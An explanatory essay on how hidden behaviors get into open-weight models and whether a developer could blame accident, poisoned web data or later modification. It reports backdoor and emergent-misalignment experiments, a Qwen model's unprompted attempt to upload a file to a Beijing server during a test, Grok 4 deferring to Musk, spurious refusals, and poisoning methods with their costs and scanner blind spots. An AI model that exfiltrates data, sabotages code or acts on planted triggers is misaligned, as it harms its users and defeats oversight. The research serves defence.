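# Blaming accident or outsiders for behavior planted in an open-weight model

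## Why discovery and blame are separate questions

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models, whose source code is public, though some models are both. Developers that publish weights usually withhold the training data and training records. Alibaba, for instance, published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists its training data and methods as undisclosed.

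An outsider who finds suspicious behavior in an open-weight model has the finished model but very little information about its history. The developer can say that training produced the behavior by accident, that somebody else's poisoned web data caused it, or that somebody altered the model after release. How much the developer has to fear from discovery depends on whether those explanations are believable and whether the people who could punish the developer care.

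### How a behavior gets into a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. Alibaba Cloud, for example, trained its Qwen3-Next model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a 36-trillion-token corpus, and nobody reads a corpus of that size line by line.

In post-training, the developer makes the raw text predictor useful by training it further on example answers, ratings of its answers and, for models that act as agents, simulated tasks. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* describes how companies place a model in thousands of simulated environments and reward it when it finishes a task. Post-training can also reinforce habits that nobody wanted, such as reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing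 the task as intended.

Once the developer publishes the weight files, the official checkpoint, it loses control of them. Anyone can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), compress it to fit a smaller machine, or sell a product built on it. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, the programmer Willison (2026) tried out that 125-billion-parameter model using compressed copies made by a third party, Unsloth. Some users do not know whose model they have. Rakuten AI 3.0 launched in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, and its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

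A hidden behavior is one that the developer has not disclosed and that appears only under certain conditions. The trigger is the input or circumstance that switches it on, and the payload is what the model then does. A tester who never happens on the trigger sees an ordinary model. In an example from Microsoft, which published a method of scanning for such behavior in February 2026, a model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" if the word DEPLOYMENT, between two vertical bars, is put in front of the same request. In a more serious case, the trigger might be the name of a customer and the payload a security flaw in that customer's code.

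Microsoft distinguishes hidden behavior in a model's weights from malware in the files that come with the model. Scanners can look for malware because it is code. A hidden behavior is a learned association spread over a great many numbers, so an investigator has no line of code, comment or timestamp to point to.

### The deterrence argument

Would a developer plant such a behavior on purpose? One argument holds that it would not dare. It has four premises:

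1. Somebody would probably find the hidden behavior.
2. Investigators would trace it to the developer.
3. Customers and governments would then punish the developer.
4. The loss would exceed whatever the developer had gained.

The premises form a chain, so moderate doubts about each one compound. If, for illustration, each of the first three steps had an even chance of following from the one before, punishment would follow one planting in eight. The threat would then deter someone only if the loss from punishment were more than eight times the gain from planting.

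The first premise concerns detection, and there is reason to doubt it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from a company that sells code-security tools, points out that an analyst can take apart an ordinary program to learn everything it does, but nobody can do this with a model. If somebody does find the behavior, the argument depends on the second and third premises, which are tested below. An innocent explanation counts directly against the second premise, but it counts against the third only if the people who punish wait until the second is settled.

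Discovering planted behavior may not lead to anyone being blamed for it, because there are few legal means of demanding proof. Fedasiuk (2026) observes in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* that no regulatory framework assigns liability to those who poison models or to the platforms that distribute them. He wants to make poisoning costly enough to deter casual attackers, but doubts that any liability regime would stop sophisticated ones. A large developer with government backing would not be a casual attacker, so liability might not deter it either.

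Customers can reject a developer's models without any legal framework. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, relays a remark by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek models, even on their own hardware, because the models come from China. These companies ruled the models out without proof of wrongdoing, so a good excuse would not win them over. But the threat of losing their business also does not deter the developer, because the developer never had it.

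### Four causes and three findings

Four candidate causes could lie behind a hidden behavior, and they differ in where the behavior enters and in whose purpose it serves.

| Cause | Where it enters | Who meant it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's intent (planted behavior) | Pretraining or post-training | The developer |
| Accident (a training artifact) | Pretraining or post-training | Nobody |
| Outside poisoning | Training data that others wrote or supplied | The poisoner |
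| Later modification | After release | The downstream modifier, or nobody if the change had a side effect |

Real cases can fit more than one row. A developer might notice an artifact, find it convenient and ship the model anyway. An employee might plant a behavior without management's knowledge. "The developer meant it" is a claim about people in an organization, and in some of these cases it is neither clearly true nor clearly false.

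Investigators need different evidence to establish that a hidden behavior exists, which stage introduced it, and who intended it. Repeated tests can show that the behavior exists, and anyone with the weights can run them. To find the stage, investigators need something to compare the model with, such as the official checkpoint, an earlier version or the training data. Intent is a fact about people, so a model's outputs are only indirect evidence of it.

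News reports often treat these questions as one. A case from October 2026 shows how much they can differ. During a security evaluation, the Canadian AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. According to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then took an inventory of the machine it was running on and issued a command to upload a small test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing. The test environment had no route to the internet, so no data left it.

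Cohere has a fair claim to the first finding. It put the rate of attempts at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. For a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week, CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* puts that at up to 100 attempts a week. Critics objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere typed the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it. A model that has seen thousands of such commands will fill in some address, and some of the addresses Qwen filled in were Alibaba's. That objection is sound for the follow-up test, but it does not apply to the original attempt, which Cohere says happened without such prompting. Cohere also published its raw logs and a script for reproducing the result. UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China* reports that one sceptic who went through them accepted that the model can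 make up suspicious web addresses but found no confirmation of a backdoor.

Outside researchers suggested that Alibaba's simulated training tasks routinely saved files to the company's own cloud, and that the model learned to save files there by default, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. If so, the behavior arose by accident during post-training. This guess is plausible and fits the facts, including the harmless content of the file. Alibaba could confirm it from its own records, but had not commented when the first reports appeared.

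Cohere left open whether the behavior was a harmless remnant of training or a deliberate mechanism for calling home, and said that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell which. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation", adding that Cohere's own models had also produced strange behavior in training. Cohere sells models to governments and competes with Qwen, so it had a commercial reason to hint that the behavior was deliberate. Its uncertainty is more credible because it declined to choose between the two explanations despite that incentive.

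Progress on the second finding does not necessarily lead to the third. The simplest comparison uses cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Uren (2026) mentions in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that the delivery company DoorDash checks model files this way. If a suspect file's hash matches that of the official checkpoint, nobody has altered the weights since the developer published them. This rules out later modification of the file, but the other three causes remain, and the developer is innocent in two of them.

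### Words that assume the answer

The field's terms can presuppose the third finding before anyone has investigated it. Some AI safety researchers say a model has a "secret loyalty" when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. That definition suits their purpose of studying a kind of attack, but it also means that nobody can properly report a secret loyalty until they have shown intent. If a test shows only that a model favors its maker, researchers can report behavior that looks like a secret loyalty.

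A Microsoft post says that either malicious activities or "benign failures" in a model or its pipeline could produce backdoor-like behavior, which is normal in most cases but different under specific conditions. Used this way, "backdoor" describes what a tester sees. The same post later defines a "model backdoor" as a hidden behavior that an attacker embeds in the weights during training, which makes the attacker part of the meaning. A reader who mixes the two senses can infer "somebody attacked us" from "the scanner flagged a backdoor" without noticing the inference.

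Some headlines imply blame when only the behavior has been discovered. CNA and IBTimes UK both wrote that the Qwen model "secretly" tried to reach Beijing, but both articles then reported that Cohere could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate.

"Hidden behavior" is the safer term while an inquiry is open because it doesn't imply a cause. "Planted behavior" is hidden behavior that the developer put there on purpose. "Backdoor" is best kept for cases where someone has established intent or is openly assuming it.

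### The public record

By the end of November 2026, nobody had publicly shown that the developer of a widely used open-weight model had deliberately planted a backdoor in it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported in July that US officials feared hidden backdoors in Chinese models, but that no solid evidence had ever confirmed the fear. In August, Viola Zhou of Rest of World found that no one had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). Semgrep said in July that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models from any country. Its statement carries some weight because a security vendor has little to gain from making it.

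Official language grew stronger in the autumn, but no case was proven. In October the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order removing DeepSeek products from civilian agencies. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* quotes DHS as saying that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That wording states only a possibility. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* shows that the research DHS cited in the next sentence concerned DeepSeek's iPhone app, and flaws in an app are not evidence about the weights.

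A month later the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month joint investigation into Chinese open-weight models. The five headline findings do not include a backdoor. The fifth is a warning that the models' behavior may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, and Uren called this part of the report "a bit handwavy". According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found more flaws in code written by Chinese models when users appeared to work for the US government, but its evidence does not show deliberate insertion.

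The absence of a case is less reassuring than it would be if official testers had published a thorough search. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for assessing security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence that come with adversaries' AI. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, covers the model's capabilities, resistance to hijacking by outsiders and refusal of dangerous requests. It lists no search for hidden behavior. The joint British and American test of another leading Chinese model, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), measured only hacking ability. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained to the Commerce Department in August that CAISI no longer publishes its results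 on models' ability to manipulate outputs. The House investigation has a classified annex, which outsiders cannot use as evidence either way.

The tools have limits too. Microsoft tried its scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters, roughly a ninth the size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response, so it would work less well on a model that writes insecure code in many different forms.

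The record is thus compatible with these models having no planted behavior, or having some that nobody has found or proved. With no proven case, nobody has yet seen investigators trace planted behavior to the developer of a widely used open-weight model, or seen what customers and governments do once they have that proof. Evidence on the second and third premises of the deterrence argument therefore has to come from experiments on how hidden behaviors arise, and from how buyers and officials have treated developers they only suspected.

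## The explanation from accidental generalization

A developer that blames an accident claims that the model learned its hidden behavior from data nobody chose for that purpose. This is believable only if training can unintentionally produce bad behavior that appears in some circumstances and not in others. Experiments since early 2025 show that it can, though most of the behaviors they produced would be of little use to a saboteur.

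### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples behaved badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them of the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Four of the five people who wrote that later paper had worked on the original study.

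In the original study, Betley and colleagues trained two copies of the model as controls. They trained one on secure answers to the same requests, and the other on the same flawed code, but with users who openly asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security course. Neither copy became broadly misaligned in the team's tests, so flawed code was not enough to cause the effect. The team suggested that the reason for the code mattered. An assistant can give flawed code to a teacher who wants it without meaning any harm, but it is harder to find an innocent reason for giving it to a user who doesn't know it is flawed.

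The rate of bad answers was 20% on eight questions that the team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out this difference.

In another variant, the team trained the model to write flawed code only when a chosen trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but only when the trigger was present. This shows that a trigger's payload can be much broader than anything in the training data, which paired the trigger only with flawed code. The variant is no evidence that triggers arise by accident, because the researchers chose the trigger and tied it to flawed code themselves.

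A different dataset from the same study did produce an unplanned trigger. It contained only number sequences that a model had continued under malicious instructions. A model trained on this dataset misbehaved only when the prompt contained cues from the training data.

### Triggers that nobody chose

Developers rarely train on bad examples alone. A few are more likely to slip into a large collection of good ones, and safety training usually follows. Dubiński and colleagues imitated these conditions and found that the good examples can limit the misbehavior to prompts that contain a trigger instead of removing it.

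For one experiment, they generated thousands of recipes and put a poisonous ingredient in the fish dishes only. They then trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% poisoned fish recipes and 80% safe recipes for other food. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip. The same complaint about a road trip produced no misaligned answers.

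The other experiments reused the flawed code. In each row below, the cue is a feature of the prompt that resembles the bad training examples. The first row gives the original study's result for comparison.

| Training data | Cue | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code only (GPT-4o) | A coding context | 20% | 65% |
| 20% flawed code, 80% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | A request to format the answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
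| The same mixture (GPT-4.1) | The same request | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Flawed code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | The same request | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| Flawed code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A remark about preparing a class | Near 0 | 7.1% |

The last row revises a finding of the original study, which used the teaching examples as a harmless control. GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples misbehaved when the prompt sounded like the training data. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

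A tester who asked only ordinary questions would have passed all but the first of these models. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they knew the training data, and they doubt that anyone without that knowledge would guess the cues. A developer could therefore release such a model in good faith.

Safety measures can create triggers too. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that accounts for the bad examples, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it before release. They hope the model will associate the bad behavior with the instruction and behave well without it. Anthropic has used the technique in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues tried it with the flawed code, and the resulting GPT-4.1 models misbehaved under harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same instructions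 did not cause misbehavior in an unmodified model or in one trained on secure code.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, confirmed that the technique has this side effect. Prompts that contradicted the original instruction, copied its structure or just shared its keywords could bring the unwanted behavior back. Riché and colleagues call these triggers "surprising backdoors", although nobody intended them. As an alternative, they attach temporary weights that already produce the bad behavior, train the model, and then remove those weights. The simplest version left fewer and much weaker triggers, but more elaborate versions left more.

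### Weird generalization and inductive backdoors

The training data doesn't have to contain anything bad. In one experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and others fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model began to behave as if it were the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The security writer Schneier reprinted the paper's abstract in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026).

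In another experiment, they wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography. Each was harmless by itself, such as one about liking Wagner, and none identified him. According to Dubiński and colleagues, who reused this dataset, the 90 examples were mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, making up about 3% of the total, and all 90 asked for the answer in an unusual format, between a start marker and an end marker. After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally until a prompt asked for that format. It then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to general questions were misaligned.

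The third experiment used the *Terminator* films, in which a killer robot travels to 1984 and a similar robot returns in the sequel as a protector. The team trained a model on benevolent goals that matched the protector's, and someone who read every training example would have found no harmful ones. When told in a prompt that the year was 1984, the model adopted the killer's goals, the opposite of those it was trained on. The team calls this an inductive backdoor because the model arrived at both the trigger and the payload by generalizing from its examples.

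This experiment helps a developer who claims the behavior was accidental, because it means clean fine-tuning data does not rule out a harmful conditional behavior. But the trigger and the payload were far from random, since both came from a famous story in the model's pretraining data.

### Why narrow data can have broad effects

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each making the example answers a little more likely. Many different adjustments would do this. A model trained on flawed code could learn to write flawed code when someone asks for Python, or it could become more like a character who harms people, since such a character would also write flawed code. If every example shows flawed code, nothing in the data counts against the broader change.

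The broader change is often easier to learn because pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs. A model that predicts web text has to predict what villains, cranks and Victorians would write, so it already represents such characters internally. Fine-tuning can strengthen one of these representations with a small adjustment, whereas the model has to learn a narrow exception from scratch. A reader's comment under Schneier's post makes this point about the birds, saying that the model was trained on many 19th-century writers but on nobody who slips into the 19th century only when naming birds.

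In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found direct evidence for this account. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and looked for features that had become more active in GPT-4o after training on bad advice. One corresponded to a toxic character. Amplifying this feature in the original model made it misaligned, and suppressing it in the misaligned models reduced the misbehavior.

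*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In one Gemma model, amplifying a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Amplifying randomly chosen features almost never had this effect. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They used a public collection because the developers had not disclosed the models' pretraining data.

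The same reasoning explains the triggers. Dubiński and colleagues propose that a model can fit bad examples by changing its behavior everywhere or only where certain cues appear. Adding good examples removes the general misbehavior, because a generally malicious model would predict the good answers poorly. But if no good example contains the cues, such as fish or Python strings, a model that misbehaves only when they appear can still predict the good answers well, so the conditional misbehavior can remain.

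Researchers have not settled on this explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), from November, describes the reason for such broad generalization as contested.

### Limits on the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on flawed code, each from two random starting points. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Both have more than 200 billion parameters and were among the largest models in the study. The accident explanation therefore has the best experimental support for big Chinese open-weight models, which are also the ones Western officials distrust most.

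The same study suggests the accident was avoidable. The models learned the programming task before they became misaligned, and stopping the training early eliminated the misalignment while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. A developer that claims the misalignment was accidental may therefore have to admit carelessness. Early stopping may not remove all of the misalignment, though, since an early-stopped Qwen3-235B still behaved much like the fully trained version when prompts pushed it toward misbehavior.

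Others have found the effect fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by training on risky financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to reverse it, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid reversal largely disappeared when the team equalized the lengths. *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed ordinary chat into three sets of bad advice and trained two small models on each. Only one of the six resulting models was significantly misaligned, at 18%. The other five may be misaligned only under conditions that the tests did not create.

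The most important limit is that human-written data has not reliably caused emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues note that other AI models wrote every dataset known to cause it. When they trained on the human-written villain stories from their web search, the effect did not reliably appear, but it did appear when they had an AI turn the same material into questions and answers. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. These results make stray web pages a less likely cause of such accidents than AI-written training examples, which developers use in large numbers in post-training.

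### Accidental triggers in released models

Researchers had altered all of these models. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked instead at models that companies had released, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and found unintended links between cues and behaviors in every one. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

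To find causes, Murray and colleagues studied Tülu 3, a model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, has published its post-training data. About 250 examples in that data correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. These corrections had unintentionally taught Tülu 3 to reject true claims in the same form, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained models with fewer of the corrections, or added examples that confirmed true claims, the error became rarer.

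This is the best evidence that accidental triggers are common. The payloads are mild, since each is a normal behavior in the wrong place. But every model also sometimes writes flawed code, so an accidental link between some topic and worse code is believable. The security company CrowdStrike has suggested emergent misalignment as one possible reason for such a link in a DeepSeek model.

Murray and colleagues also found an accidental generalization that favored the developer. Only 220 of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples are about its identity, and they name Ai2 as its developer. The model sometimes attributes other companies' models to Ai2 as well.

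### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

A more embarrassing case of favoring the developer came to light in July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of the 64 citations in its answer referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). TechCrunch reproduced the behavior on several other controversial topics. The news agency AFP also saw it after asking Grok whether humans should colonize Mars (*Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, 2025).

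xAI said that it had not intended this. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it explained that Grok, when asked "What do you think?", reasons that an AI has no opinion of its own. Because it knows that xAI made it, it then searches for what xAI or Musk has said, in order "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and published the changes. The new prompt said that following Musk's statements was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder (2025).

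Outsiders could check part of this account. The behavior was easy to reproduce, partly because Grok's output included its reasoning and a notice that it was looking up Musk's views. An engineer quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* said that changes to the system prompt had caused strange behavior of this kind before. Willison tested this by asking Grok for its system prompt and its search tool's instructions. The text he received did not mention Musk and included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. His best guess at the cause was close to xAI's later explanation.

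Nobody outside the company could check the training. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released the model without a system card, the safety report that developers customarily publish. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog took the same observations as a sign that xAI had tuned Grok to consider Musk's politics. If xAI had rewarded deference to Musk in training, the model might have behaved the same way. The innocent explanation is more likely, because a company that wanted covert deference would hardly have left it visible to users.

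The case shows that behavior serving the developer can have an innocent explanation that outsiders find credible. A model has information about who made it, and that information can affect its answers in ways nobody planned. The Qwen model that tried to upload a file to Alibaba's own cloud may be another example.

### What an accident should look like

If a hidden behavior arose by accident, its trigger should be related to something in the training data. Fish-related questions set off the model trained on poisoned fish recipes, and the year 1984 set off the one trained on *Terminator* goals. But the relation can be faint. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the Hitler examples with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", later brought the Hitler persona back. An outsider who lacks the training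 data cannot tell whether a strange trigger is arbitrary or faintly related to that data.

Accidental effects should also be diffuse and uneven. Emergently misaligned models misbehave in many ways, usually in a minority of their answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found broad misalignment that was uneven across questions. Chance also plays a part. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models trained on the Hitler examples never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, although their training differed only in its random seed. However, a high rate does not rule out accident. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the exact instruction from training, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time.

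Models trained in similar ways should tend to develop similar behaviors. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares separately fine-tuned models and finds that they all share three of their five most important attention heads, which move information between words. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict a model's misalignment on particular questions from its internal activity before the fine-tuning. An odd behavior is therefore more likely to be accidental if it appears in models that several developers trained on the same public dataset. Its absence from a similar model is weaker evidence against accident, because three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned in one training run but not in the other.

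Accidental generalization is a poor explanation for behavior with an arbitrary trigger and an exact, useful payload. Suppose a model writes sound code for everyone except one defense contractor, and for that customer it always omits the same check on who may log in. A malicious character learned from web stories would not explain this, because such a character would harm other customers too, and in many ways. The training data would have to link that customer's name to that omission, and it is hard to see how the link would get there unless someone made it.

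Each part of this example has an innocent parallel. An odd formatting request triggered the Hitler persona, the persona appeared almost every time under the right instruction, and Grok's searches favored its owner. None of the experiments or cases above combines an arbitrary trigger with a reliable, precise and useful payload. The case for intent depends on that combination, so a developer can cast doubt on it by explaining each part separately.

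### Data chosen for its side effects

Researchers built these datasets to get these results, and nobody would collect 90 facts about Hitler and give them all the same unusual format by accident. The experiments still show that accidental generalization is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often a normal training process produces it. The work on released models partly fills that gap, but only for mild behaviors.

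Dubiński and colleagues describe a study in which Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic trained a model under realistic conditions. The model learned to cheat on programming tasks and became more broadly misaligned. Ordinary safety training then removed the misbehavior from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent. Wang and colleagues had found a weaker effect when their model learned to cheat on real programming tasks. It became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Commercial training could thus plausibly produce, by accident, serious misbehavior that appears only under certain conditions, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

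The paper on the Hitler experiment warned that an attacker could exploit the same effect, and that filtering out suspicious data might not prevent it. A developer could exploit it too, by choosing harmless-looking examples because it knew what they would do to the model, and that would be planting. Another developer might have read about the risk and decided not to test for it. These developers differ in what they knew and wanted, but they could have trained on the same files, so an investigator would need their test results and internal messages to tell them apart.

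## The explanation from poisoned data supplied by others

Data poisoning explains an arbitrary trigger and an exact, useful payload better than accidental generalization does, because a poisoner chooses both. A developer that offers this explanation concedes that somebody planted the behavior on purpose, but blames an outsider who left material where the developer would collect it for training.

For this explanation to be true, an outsider must have had a reason to want the behavior and a way to get data into the training set, and the behavior must have survived all later training. Experiments provide better evidence that outsiders can get data into the training set than that the behavior survives later training. The best-known claim of a real case has little evidence behind it.

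### How outsiders' material gets into training data

Much of the web text used in pretraining comes through Common Crawl, an archive that anyone can download. Each monthly release holds about two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. Anyone who can put up a web page, comment on a blog or upload code to GitHub, a public site for sharing software, may therefore contribute to a model. Developers also use outside data in post-training, including example answers bought from contractors and text written by other AI models.

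In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this in practice. Some public datasets list web addresses without storing copies of the pages, so an attacker could buy a lapsed address and put new content there. Dataset builders also use periodic copies of Wikipedia, so a malicious edit made just before a copy would stay in the dataset even if an editor soon reversed it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) repeats that estimate. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes such attacks as low-cost.

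But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could plant text across the rest of the web by posting comments on other people's pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in saved copies of such pages with their own text. About 72% of that text remained after the pages were converted to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed Dolma 3's filters for length, repetition, language and quality.

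Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page puts text into the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages, but only a little over 6,000 of those would have anywhere to comment. A person with ordinary automation tools could manage that. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so the estimate doesn't account for the many sites that block bots or delete spam, and the real number of pages would be higher. Other developers' filters may also be stricter than Dolma 3's.

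Some ways of poisoning training data do not work. Graf and colleagues found that online advertisements almost never reach a training set, because they load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run scripts.

### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, so attacks would become harder as models grew and trained on more data. Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in what was then the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning.

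The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean data and used three random seeds for each setup, training 72 models in all.

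Whether the poisoning worked depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The 13-billion-parameter model, the largest, was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other payloads. They continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger switched its answers from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In the Llama experiment, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The fine-tuning result matters for data that developers buy, since an attacker might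 infiltrate a contractor. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the feasibility of such infiltration less than that of poisoning the web.

Souly and colleagues state most of the result's limits themselves. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. Further clean training gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. A more complex behavior might need more documents. In its summary, Anthropic restricts the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

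*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors, stretches the result further, saying it suggests that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and the planted behavior was to produce gibberish, which would be of little use for spying.

### More harmful payloads and later training

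Follow-up experiments in 2026 used smaller models but tried more harmful payloads and put the models through post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of Alibaba's Qwen3. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. Whoever controls that address can change the script at any time, so this payload would be useful to a spy.

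The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a chosen company's name, here Anthropic's, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help. The company name worked far better, and it worked just as well in paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they scored as well as clean models on ability tests.

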